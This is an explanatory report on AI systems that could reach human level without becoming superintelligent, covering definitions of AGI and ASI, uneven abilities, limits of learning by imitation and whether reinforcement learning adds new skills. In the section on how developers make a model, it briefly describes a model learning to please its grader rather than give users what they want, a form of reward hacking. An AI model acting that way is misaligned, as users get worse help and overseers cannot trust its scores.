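# AI systems that reach human level but stay below superintelligence

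## What counts as human-level and what counts as superintelligent

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-level AI, is an AI system about as capable as a typical person on most cognitive tasks, such as reading, planning, calculating, writing or learning a new skill. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a general system that far exceeds people, and even large organised groups of experts, on virtually all such tasks. Many of the largest AI companies say they aim to build AGI, and some researchers expect ASI to follow soon after. Development might also stop between the two, or pause there for years, because the methods stop producing improvements or because people decide to go no further.

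How plausible it is that AI systems will reach human level but stay below superintelligence depends a lot on how the two levels are defined. The definitions that researchers at Google DeepMind now use leave a very wide range of ability between them. There would be almost no range if superintelligence only meant "somewhat better than a typical person".

### The two marks and the distance between them

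In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report published in June and since revised, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) take AGI to be a system roughly as intelligent as a single human, by which they mean median human performance on most cognitive tasks. They expect the first such system to already be superhuman at many tasks, because current models are superhuman in many respects and mainly lack breadth.

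Their bar for ASI is far higher. In virtually every domain of human activity, the system would have to reliably outperform a hypothetical group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and written knowledge of 2010. The definition needs a cutoff date because people with unlimited tools could match any superintelligence by building one and asking it for the answer.

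The comparison for AGI is one person of ordinary ability, while the comparison for superintelligence is twenty thousand experts working for ten years. That is 200,000 person-years, about the effort of a whole specialised research field.

Both marks are informal points on a continuous scale. Behind them stands a formal measure, the Legg–Hutter score, which averages an agent's performance over all tasks that a computer could in principle simulate:

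$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, $\mu$ is a task environment, $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected reward in that environment, and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simpler tasks count for more. Nobody can compute this number exactly, and Genewein and colleagues say they do not use it literally. It lets them treat intelligence as a matter of degree without setting an exact threshold.

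A generalist that performs at expert level across a broad set of tasks, but no higher, fits neither definition. They think it would arguably be a form of superintelligence, between their AGI and their ASI, but they don't need a name for it to make their argument, so they don't give it one. It may still be the most important case for the question of stopping short of superintelligence. No living person is at once a good cardiologist, a good tax lawyer and a good compiler engineer. A system with all three skills would have broader expertise than any human, even if it were no better than a specialist in each field.

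### Levels in between

An older scheme, from *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), sorts systems by performance (how well they do tasks) and generality (how wide a range of tasks they can do). The examples in the table come from that paper and date from 2023 and 2024.

| Level | Minimum performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT as of 2023 |
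| 2 Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none yet |
| 3 Expert | 90th percentile | grammar checkers, image generators | none yet |
| 4 Virtuoso | 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none yet |
| 5 Superhuman | better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none yet (this cell is ASI) |

A general system's level is the minimum performance it reaches on most tasks, so a Competent AGI may be superhuman at a few tasks. Morris and colleagues don't specify what share of tasks counts as "most", but they say it will probably be very high and below 100 percent.

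Genewein and colleagues equate their AGI with the Competent level, but the two match only loosely because the grid's percentiles refer to adults who already have the skill in question. This makes little difference for everyday writing, but in tax law the median practitioner is far above the median human, who cannot do the job at all. The two schemes also differ at the top. In the grid, a general system that outperforms every individual human counts as superintelligent, but under the 2026 definition it could still fall short if a coordinated research field outperformed it.

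Other definitions set the human level differently. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, scored across ten equally weighted areas of cognition, including reasoning, memory and perception. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 percent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 percent, with long-term memory storage among the worst deficits. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, which Morris and colleagues place closer to their Virtuoso level than to Competent. People can therefore agree about what a system does and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

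The grid's other axis, generality, has also been criticized for being a yes-or-no property. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria for such systems, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel raised this objection in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) and proposed five levels of generality, graded by the breadth of tasks an agent has mastered. The objection seems right, since a system that covers all of biology is broader than a chess program but less general than a person.

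"Below superintelligence" covers a machine no better than an average clerk, one that is expert in every profession, and one that outperforms any living person but not a well-run institute. These systems would affect the world very differently, and an argument that one of them is safe or stable may not apply to the others.

### Uneven ability

The definitions above treat a system as having a single level, but a real system's abilities vary by task. Researchers call current models "jagged" because their abilities are very high in some areas and surprisingly low in others. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) suggest treating a level of AGI as a floor, with some abilities well above it. They also warn that human-level does not mean human-like, since a system can match people on average with a pattern of strengths that no person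 has.

They propose a way to measure this. For each task, take the model's score $x$, subtract the human average $\mu$ and divide by the human standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$z = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Values beyond a set limit, such as ±3, count as that limit, so that one extreme strength cannot outweigh the rest. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these values across tasks. It is zero for a system that is equally good, or equally bad, at every task relative to people.

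The worked example uses two tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 on a mathematics competition where the human average was 6.24 and the standard deviation 3.5, so $z$ is 1.99. It scored 41 percent on a set of visual puzzles where the human average was 64.2 percent, so $z$ is −1.02 and the index is 1.50. The later Gemini 3 Pro has $z$ values of 2.29 and 0.47 and an index of 0.91, so it is better at both tasks and its performance is more even across them. The example illustrates the method but is weak evidence about the trend, because it covers only two tasks and the mathematics baseline comes from a strong group of competitors. Both models are also old by late-2026 standards.

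The evidence for newer systems is mostly the judgement of experienced users. Ethan Mollick, who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, describes one test in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny USB keyboard into a game console. The model read the code of the two apps that control the device, worked out how to drive its lights and joystick, and wrote six games, all on the first try and without public instructions that he knew of. Mollick counts a system as AGI if it matches most human experts at the majority of intellectual work that people can do on a computer, and he judges that the model almost meets this bar. It still falls well behind people in important areas, but he finds these gaps harder to describe because they no longer consist of simple errors or invented facts.

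Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but is very bad at working out what the user wanted. He had thought models no longer failed in this way. This is one reviewer's judgment, though it draws on many users' reactions. Earlier in the autumn, OpenAI announced solutions to several famous open problems in mathematics, but outside experts have yet to confirm some of them, the Hindustan Times reported in *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

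The usual example of a simple task that models fail is reading an analogue clock. *Найкращі моделі ШІ провалюють завдання для першокласників* (2026), on the Ukrainian site InternetUA, cites figures from Stanford's AI Index 2026 showing that models read one correctly only about half the time. That figure is second-hand and older than the autumn's models. If Mollick is right about the newest gaps, such examples may be going out of date.

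With a profile like this, there may be no single moment when AI reaches human level, because its faster skills may pass the human median years before its slower ones reach it. Mathematics shows how one skill can cross the human range by itself. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* reports that in 2021 an OpenAI system scored 55 percent on a test of basic sums, while children aged nine to twelve scored 60. In 2023 the company's top model scored 700 out of 800 on the mathematics part of the SAT, the American college entrance test, and by autumn 2026 an internal model was working beyond anything humans had solved. The ability to understand what a user meant has clearly not improved as fast.

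Jaggedness, or unevenness across abilities, also matters for the upper threshold. ASI requires superiority on virtually all tasks, so a system with a few persistent weaknesses falls short by definition, however strong it is elsewhere. Morris, Altman and colleagues think that very jagged systems could transform society before their weakest abilities reach AGI level. They also allow that jaggedness may be temporary, because a sufficiently advanced system could teach itself whatever it lacks.

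### How developers make a current model

Some of the unevenness comes from how developers build these systems. A modern model is a neural network, made up of billions or trillions of numbers called weights. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the network's score on some task, as Aguirre (2025) explains in *Keep the Future Human*, an essay arguing against building AGI. The model's strengths depend heavily on what the score measures.

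In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, uses the sliding puzzle with fifteen numbered tiles to show why this task can produce much skill. He writes each solved puzzle as a sentence in a language of 17 symbols. The sentence gives the starting board in sixteen symbols, then one symbol for each tile moved, then a full stop. Given the starting board, a model that predicts the next symbol is predicting the next move. If it did so consistently for any scrambled board, one could argue that it had learned to solve the puzzle. Human text likewise records people calculating, arguing and writing programs, and predicting it well requires some of the same abilities.

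The next stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts problems, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes the kind of output that scored well more likely. Nobody has to show the model a correct solution. RL works best where checking is easy and reliable, which is one reason models improved so fast at mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong. There is no such test for whether a reply gave the user what she wanted, and a model may learn to please the grader instead. Mowshowitz suspects something like this in Astra. Morris, Altman and colleagues also suggest that RL on checkable answers may make models more jagged, though they have not tested it.

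A trained model's ability depends partly on how much computation it uses to answer a question. Its operator can let it use more, usually by having it generate long intermediate reasoning before the final answer or make several attempts in parallel. The same weights then solve harder problems, but each answer costs more. A claim that a model is at a given level is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the amount of computation.

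All these stages depend on effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year hardware delivers 1.5 times more computation per dollar, spending on it grows 2.5 times and algorithms become 3 times more efficient. Together, these factors multiply effective compute by about 11 each year, which they round down to 10. They stress that each factor is uncertain and that nobody knows how reliably more effective compute will keep improving ability.

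### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

A single scale from "less capable" to "more capable" leaves out distinctions that matter for any attempt to stop partway. Aguirre separates autonomy (acting without supervision), generality (breadth of tasks) and intelligence (skill at a task). He reserves "AGI" for systems that combine all three at or above top human level, which is stricter than this report's use of the term. The distinction is useful even if one rejects his definition.

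| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine (Stockfish) | low: proposes a move for a position | very low: one game | beyond every human player |
| Protein-structure predictor (AlphaFold) | low: returns a structure for a sequence | very low: one scientific task | above the world's top scientists at that task |
| Chatbot | low: replies when a user asks | high | uneven, from expert to poor |
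| Coding agent | high: plans a job, then runs and corrects its own code | medium as a product, high in the underlying model | expert at much programming, uneven elsewhere |

The entries for AlphaFold's and Stockfish's skill follow Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues. The rest is a rough classification. Their own autonomy scale has six steps: no AI, tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and fully autonomous agent. It rates how a person and a machine work together, so training with a chess program counts as collaboration even though the program never acts outside the board.

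Greater capability allows an AI system to be used more autonomously but doesn't require it. A developer who had built an AGI could still choose to run it only on request. Today's chatbots and coding agents, for example, may run on the same model but differ in the software around it and the permissions the operator grants.

### Three ways of staying below

The first possibility is that the training method limits how skilled models can become. Models learn mostly from what people have written, and on this hypothesis their skill stops rising near that of the people who wrote it, whatever the developers want. The limit would last until somebody found a method without it. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least if one counts many copies working together.

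A limit is by choice when developers could go further but do not. Aguirre proposes hard legal caps on the computation used to train and run AI systems, with security features in the chips to help enforce them. A company might instead withhold a dangerous skill or autonomy from its systems. These limits last only as long as the people who could break them comply or can be stopped.

Restricting an AI system's scope keeps its generality low but lets its intelligence rise. AlphaFold, for example, is superhuman but nowhere near superintelligent, because it does only one thing. It is unclear how much of what people want from advanced AI a collection of such systems could supply, or whether anyone would be content with them once a general model could do the same jobs.

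## What a model can learn by imitating people

The idea that a training method could by itself hold AI near human level rests on imitation learning, which means training a model to reproduce or predict what people do or write. Pretraining is by far the largest example. The argument for such a limit, the human-data ceiling, goes like this:

1. Training rewards a model for matching human output.
2. A model that matched human output perfectly would perform as people do.
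3. So a model that learns by imitation stops improving at human level.

The argument covers imitation but not reinforcement learning, so a ceiling on imitation would not necessarily limit finished systems. It would still determine how much other methods have to add to reach superintelligence.

### What the prediction loss rewards

"Human level" could mean the level of the average writer, the best writer or all the writers together. The loss, the number that training is meant to reduce, determines which of these a perfect imitator would reach.

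Given some text $x$, the model assigns a probability $q(y|x)$ to each possible next piece $y$. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece that came next. For example, the loss is 0.69 if the model gave that piece 50 percent and 3.0 if it gave 5 percent.

Now suppose that $k$ people wrote the training data, that each is equally likely to have written any passage, and that person $i$ continues $x$ with $y$ with probability $f_i(y|x)$. The data then follow the mixture

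$$\bar f(y|x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y|x)$$

and the model's expected loss on $x$ is

$$-\sum_y \bar f(y|x)\,\log q(y|x) \;=\; H(\bar f) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar f \,\|\, q)$$

The term $H(\bar f)$ is the writers' unpredictability, which no model can remove. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model's probabilities are from the mixture. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are identical. So the loss is lowest for a model that reproduces everyone in the data in the right proportions, rather than any one person.

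*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a perfect imitator can never beat the best person in its data, because its score is the average of the scores of the people it imitates. If one chess player scores 90 and another scores 10, a perfect imitator of both scores 50. In this simple setting, the ceiling argument if anything sets the limit too high, since the imitator only reaches the average.

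Real text puts the model in a better position than this because the context reveals a lot about who is writing. After a page of a physics paper, the next sentence almost certainly comes from a physicist, so a good predictor's mixture shifts towards physicists. The model then matches the kind of person who writes such text, who may be very skilled.

### Sampling temperature

Developers don't have to use a model's probabilities as they are. To generate text, a program draws each next piece at random according to those probabilities, and a setting called temperature changes them first. At temperature $T$, an option with probability $p_i$ gets the new probability

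$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At $T=1$, the probabilities don't change. Lowering $T$ below 1 shifts probability from unlikely options to likely ones. As $T$ approaches zero, the program always picks the most likely option.

In a hypothetical chess position, experts play the best move 40 percent of the time and each of six errors 10 percent of the time. At $T=0.5$ the exponent $1/T$ is 2, so the best move gets a weight of 0.16 and each error gets 0.01. The best move's share is 0.16 out of 0.22, or about 73 percent. At $T=0.25$ it is about 98 percent. No expert plays that well, even though the model learned only from the experts' moves.

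The errors cancel out in this example because they are scattered. Suppose instead that the experts make the same mistake 40 percent of the time, play the best move 30 percent of the time, and make each of three other errors 10 percent of the time.

| Temperature | Scattered errors: best move | Shared mistake: best move | Shared mistake: that mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 32% | 57% |
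| 0.25 | 98% | 24% | 75% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 5% | 95% |

When most of the players a model imitates make the same mistake, a small reduction in sampling temperature improves its play very slightly by removing rare errors. Reducing the temperature further makes the model play worse than those players, because low temperature works like a majority vote and favors the shared mistake.

### Chess models that beat their sources

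Zhang and colleagues call it transcendence when a model performs better than every expert whose behaviour it learned from. Their main theorem is that the model beats the best expert at and below some temperature if and only if it would do so by always choosing its likeliest answer. (Their proofs use a slightly different temperature formula, but both formulas give the likeliest answer as $T$ goes to zero.) They also prove that this condition holds for data from a single expert who is right except for random slips, and for data from several experts who are each right in a different area and guess elsewhere.

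They then tested the idea on about a billion games played by people on the website Lichess in 2023. They made three datasets from these games, with players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500. They trained a small transformer, the standard network design for language models, on each dataset to predict the next character of the written game record. The models never received the rules, the board position or the players' ratings. Each model played 300 games against three settings of the chess program Stockfish. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

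At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The gain came mostly from a small number of positions. For the 1000 model, Stockfish's estimate of the average chance of winning rose only from 37.8 to 40.0 percent, but in some positions it rose much more. This fits the idea that weak players mostly play reasonably but make different blunders at key moments.

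The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not play better than the players it learned from. Zhang and colleagues think its data lacked variety. In their view, a 1000-rated player plays like a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, but the difference between 1500-rated and 2000-rated players is more than random slips. They found that players' moves in common positions varied less in the datasets with higher rating cut-offs. This supports their explanation, although the measure leaves out most of the middle game, where nearly every position is unique. The experiment also does not rule out that a network with only 50 million weights, working from the move list alone, is unable to play much better than 1500 whatever its data.

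The experiment shows that imitators can beat the people they imitate, but it gives little evidence that they can keep improving. The improvement was up to 500 rating points, to about the level of a decent amateur. Zhang and colleagues themselves warn that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not.

### Other ways to beat every source

Majority voting is not the only way for a group to outperform its members. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, distinguish three ways, each of which needs something different from the data:

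- **Skill denoising** is the averaging out of errors seen in the chess models. It requires that different people make different errors.
- **Skill selection** means giving each question the answer of the people who know the subject. It requires people to write more about what they know than about what they don't.
- **Skill generalization** means combining what different people know to answer a question that none of them could answer alone. It requires enough examples of facts being combined for the model to learn how to combine others.

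To test these, the researchers built a large web of invented facts, using fictional names so that no model could have seen the facts before. Simulated experts, each with some false beliefs, wrote paragraphs about these facts, and the researchers trained language models on the paragraphs.

In the denoising experiment, each expert knew only 20 percent of the facts. A model trained on 100 such experts answered more than 80 percent of the questions correctly at low temperature. At a temperature of 1, it answered close to 20 percent correctly, as expected from the mathematics of the mixture.

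For selection, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 areas of expertise and varied how much the experts kept to their own. With enough experts, the models came close to perfect accuracy even when each expert knew just 1 percent of the facts. With two experts $a$ and $b$, a model can only beat both if

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[(r_x(f_a)-r_x(f_b))\,(g(a|x)-g(b|x))\big] > 0$$

where $r_x(f_a)$ is how well $a$ does on question $x$ and $g(a|x)$ is the probability that a text about $x$ comes from $a$. In words, the better expert on a question has to be the one who tends to write about it. If a lawyer writes only about law and a cryptographer only about cryptography, a perfect imitator of both is already better than either, with no change of temperature. The earlier proof that a perfect imitator cannot beat the best expert doesn't apply here, because it assumed that everyone writes equally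 about everything.

Generalization was much harder. One expert might know which town a person comes from, and another might know who founded that town. The model had to name the founder of the person's town. It had learned almost all of the single facts, but it answered only 34 percent of these combined questions, while a simple guessing rule scored 20 percent. Varied wording raised the model's score to 37 percent. When the model could write down the intermediate step first, it scored over 60 percent, because the problem then split into two questions, each of which an expert in the data could answer.

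A language model's training data seem likely to meet the condition for selection much of the time, since lawyers write more about law than cryptographers do. The condition for denoising is less certain to hold, because people share misconceptions and whole professions have been wrong together. At most, selection and denoising could provide the best available answer on every subject with the slips removed, which is roughly the expert-level generalist that falls between AGI and superintelligence. Abreu and colleagues say that their scheme leaves out skill discovery, which means acquiring a skill that nobody in the data had.

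### Predicting a person and being one

Matching human output, which training rewards, seems to require only human-level ability. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), a writer on AI risk, asks whether predicting all the text on the internet requires more intelligence than that of the smartest person who wrote any of it.

Predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Suppose each line of a list gives the product of two prime numbers and then the primes. Whoever made the list only had to multiply, but a model that reads from left to right sees the product first and has to factor it, which is far harder for large numbers. Similarly, scientists write the results section of a paper after seeing what their experiment showed, while a model has to predict the results without having seen them. People also spend hours on a text that the model has to predict piece by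 piece, with a fixed amount of computation for each piece.

Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to mistakes. Somebody who can predict exactly which errors you'll make doesn't have to be prone to them, just as an actress can play a fool convincingly without being one. He concludes that these models' task is harder than being a human.

Critics in the discussion below the essay objected to the comparison because the difficulty of prediction depends on the accuracy required. Predicting text well enough to pass as a typical person is clearly easier than predicting it almost perfectly. A defender made the narrower claim that the loss keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human ability. This seems right, and it is enough to refute the idea that training itself creates no pressure to go further. But it doesn't show that any real model will exceed human ability, since a loss can reward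 a skill such as factoring large numbers forever without producing a network that has it.

A predictor can also work out more than it writes. If a model can tell that the writer of a passage is about to make a mistake, it gets the lowest loss by predicting the mistake. A model could therefore have skills above the human level that don't appear in its answers until a prompt, a lower temperature or further training brings them out.

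### Copying a skill and copying the way people learn

People can learn to do things that nobody could do before, and it's less clear that a model can pick up this ability by imitation than that it can pick up existing skills. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. Most current systems lack this ability. They can use new information in their context, the text they are given, but their weights stay the same. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares them to patients who can follow a conversation but remember nothing of it the next day.

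The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, argues that a model can't learn how to keep learning by imitating people. A model can imitate a person as they are today, he writes, and it can imitate the same person after a month of studying a new branch of mathematics. But it can't imitate the process that changes the person during that month, at least not well enough to continue into fields of knowledge that don't exist yet.

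Byrnes's reason is that learning, in a brain or a program, changes weights over very many steps that build on one another. An imitator with frozen weights would have to simulate all those changes in the temporary activity of its network. Byrnes accepts that an ideal learner with unlimited computing power could do this by searching every possible program for the one that does the learning. He thinks a transformer cannot, because getting the result of millions of learning steps requires running those steps, and that means running a learning algorithm rather than an imitation.

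In a separate exchange, Byrnes offered a test case based on AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learns board games by playing against itself:

1. Train AlphaZero at chess up to a rating of 2500, about grandmaster level, and stop.
2. Train a transformer on the complete record of AlphaZero's rise from 0 to 2500.
3. Freeze the transformer's weights, let it continue the trend, and see whether it reaches 3500.

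Byrnes was sure that it would not. The researcher he was debating, whose plan for safe AI relies on imitating people, first agreed, but then said that only current methods would fail. A future imitator could succeed, in this researcher's view, if it had a chess simulator and played about as many games as AlphaZero does.

Another participant described how a language model might do something similar for Go. It would write out a position with an estimate of each move's value, then write out the positions that could follow, correct its estimates based on what it found, and train on the corrected version. Byrnes did not particularly object to this, because the last step changes the weights, and he claimed only that some such step is necessary. The dispute on that point is largely about what counts as imitation. Both sides allow that a system could start by imitating people and then learn in another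 way.

A more substantive objection, which several people made to Byrnes, is that a model can write down what it has worked out and read it later, so it doesn't have to do all its learning in one pass through the network. Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which someone removes all linear algebra from the training data, gives the trained model linear algebra textbooks in its context, and asks it to extend the subject. He predicts that the model would fail because every concept in the books depends on others it doesn't have, and its own notes would have the same problem. One critic thought that RL might teach a model to write explanations that it can absorb quickly. According to Byrnes, nobody has run the experiment.

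There is a little evidence from smaller systems that a model can imitate a learning process. In one commenter's test, a network learned to imitate a program that works out by trial which of several slot machines pays best. The network trained on runs of 50 steps and kept learning successfully up to step 100. The imitation was real, but the process was very simple, and the network only had to continue it for twice as long as in training. Byrnes asks of larger claims of this kind whether the student ever found a strategy better than the best one its teacher had shown it. He knows of no case, and a commenter who offered one withdrew it after rereading the graph.

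Byrnes also points out that mathematicians had not seen language models produce useful new concepts. He wrote this before OpenAI's mathematics announcements in the autumn of 2026, so it may be out of date, though solving a known problem doesn't always require a new concept. He does not conclude that language models can't scale to superintelligence. If he is right, imitation can teach a model what people have already worked out, but it needs something else to go further.

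### The imitation plateau

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, described a scenario in which imitation matures before other approaches to AI. She suggested that imitating a person may be easier than acting well in the world at large. With enough computing power, a learning algorithm might closely represent a human mind, but the world as a whole is far too complicated for that. Researchers could therefore build something close to human-level AI while still lacking some of the ideas behind general intelligence.

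She called the result an imitation plateau. AGI would exist and automate work on a large scale, but would not get much more capable for some time. The imitators would still beat people in some respects, because developers could run them faster, filter out random errors and always simulate a person on a good day. The plateau would end when somebody found the missing ideas, perhaps with the imitators' help.

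One critic expected longer streams of thought to take AI past the plateau almost at once. Most human reasoning is never written down, so internet text is a poor record of how people think. Models that imitate people with roughly human ability could write out the missing reasoning, and developers could train new models on it. Those new models would resemble very well-educated people who coordinate well. For the plateau to last, they would have to run no faster than people and remain less effective than very clever people. The critic thought this unlikely because a trained model already cost so little to run.

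Kosoy replied that a longer stream of thought may simply take proportionally more computation, whereas a different algorithm would have produced far better thoughts. Imitation also can't separate the parts of a thought that help reach the goal from those that make no difference, such as the choice between two phrasings, so the model has to learn both. She conceded that the plateau could be short. Training usually takes much more computation than running the trained model, so the first human-level imitators would probably run faster than people from the start.

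That exchange dates from the time of GPT-3. Models now routinely write out long reasoning, much as the critic expected. But developers improved this reasoning largely with RL, so its success doesn't show how well models would reason if trained by imitation alone.

Kosoy also thought a shortage of data might make the plateau last. There may be enough text to imitate an average worker but much less to imitate a good AI researcher, since there are few of them. The amount of data needed may also grow with how long the imitator has to think coherently. In that case, imitators could take over many jobs that consist of short tasks but still be unable to do AI research, where a single line of thought can run for months.

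## Whether progress stops where human data ends

A shortage of examples to imitate matters less if a system can learn from the results of its own attempts. Programs that play the board game Go switched from imitation to this kind of learning in 2017.

### Go without human games

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. DeepMind had first trained a network to predict the moves in a large collection of games between strong human players, then improved it by having it play against versions of itself. The match did not show whether AlphaGo could have reached that level without the human games.

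*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, the next version of AlphaGo, which learned without human games. It was given only the rules and started by playing at random. After three days of training, it beat the version that had played Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. The researchers also trained a similar network on human games, which predicted the moves of human professionals better than AlphaGo Zero did but played worse.

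AlphaGo Zero learned by repeating four steps:

1. The network looks at a position, gives each move a probability and estimates who will win.
2. A search program uses these numbers to explore many possible continuations, and so chooses better moves than the network would alone.
3. The program plays a whole game against itself in this way, and the rules determine the winner.
4. Training adjusts the network to match the search's choices and to predict the actual winner.

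The program's search always chooses somewhat better moves than its network does alone, so the network always has something to learn from it. Nobody needs to know the best move, because the rule for winning eventually shows which choices were good. The program plays against itself, so its opponent improves at the same rate. It wins about half its games whether it is a beginner or a champion, which makes the results informative at every level. Very few tasks outside games have all of these features.

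### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

The closest equivalent for language models is reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards. A program checks the model's final answer to a mathematics problem against the known solution, or runs tests on code the model wrote. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives these automatic checks as one reason RL became central to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1.

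In GRPO, a common version of the method, the model makes a group of attempts at the same problem. Each attempt $i$ gets a reward $r_i$ of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The program then calculates how much better or worse the attempt was than the rest of the group:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma_r$ its standard deviation. If two of eight attempts are right, each of those gets a value of about 1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. Training makes the text of the attempts with positive values more likely and that of the others less likely.

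If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so every value is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the problems a model most needs to learn from are the ones that give it no signal. AlphaGo Zero didn't have this difficulty because its opponent was never too strong for it.

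### Whether this training adds abilities

A model that gets more answers right after RL may have learned to solve new problems, or it may have become more reliable at problems it could already solve now and then. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate the two with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If a model makes $n$ attempts at a problem and $c$ of them are right, the estimate is

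$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

A model that solves a problem 2 percent of the time has a pass@1 of 2 percent but a pass@256 of over 99 percent. If RL only makes such rare successes more frequent, the trained model should be far ahead at $k=1$, and the base model (the model before RL) should catch up as $k$ grows.

Yue and colleagues found this in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The table shows their results for a model with 7 billion weights on 821 competition problems that weren't used in its training.

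| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 steps of RL | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The trained model became nearly three times as likely to solve a problem on the first attempt, but the number of problems it could solve at all fell. On the 2024 AIME, an American competition with 30 problems, another RL-trained model solved 19 given many attempts. The base model solved the same 19 and four more.

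Yue and colleagues explain the contrast with Go by the number of possible outputs. There are so many possible texts that a language model would almost never find a correct answer to reinforce unless it started from what it learned in pretraining. But its attempts then stay close to what pretraining made likely. They did raise the whole curve by training the model on solutions written by a stronger model, which is still a form of imitation.

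One objection is that the base model may have been guessing. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt as a success only if the reasoning was also correct. By that measure, the RL-trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems even with 1,024 attempts. The effect was smaller on easier tests, and there was no improvement on a set with many physics problems. A small language model judged the reasoning, though Wen and colleagues checked some of its verdicts by hand. Guessing can't explain the whole pattern, because Yue and colleagues also found it in programming, where it is very hard to pass every test by luck. They also read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest problems it solved in an easier mathematics set, and found at least one sound solution for 24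 of them.

RL may need longer training to produce new abilities. The developers of ProRL, a recipe for much longer RL, reported that it did produce them. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) tested two ProRL models with thousands of attempts per question. The second version solved 48 questions that the base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model could solve. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, ProRL answered 96 percent correctly at the first attempt and the base model 12 percent, but both reached 100 percent with 2,048 attempts. ProRL stayed ahead at every number of attempts on a few kinds of puzzle, but these were exceptions.

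The choice of task seems to matter more than the length of training. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes experiments by Yuan and colleagues (2025) in which models first learned single functions such as $f$ and $g$. RL then taught them to calculate $f(g(x))$, a combination absent from the earlier training. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that RL adds real ability only when pretraining has covered the task thinly and the problems are at the edge of what the model can do. Pretraining covers the tasks in standard mathematics and coding tests heavily, which would explain why Yue and colleagues saw no gain.

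Combining known skills is still easier than finding a new approach. In *Select and Improve* (2026), researchers taught some models to reason only forwards from the given facts, others only backwards from the goal, and others both ways. RL taught the models with both strategies to choose the right one for each problem, but models with one strategy got no better at problems that needed the other. *OMEGA* (2025) likewise reports accuracy near zero, before and after RL, on most mathematics problems that required a new kind of solution.

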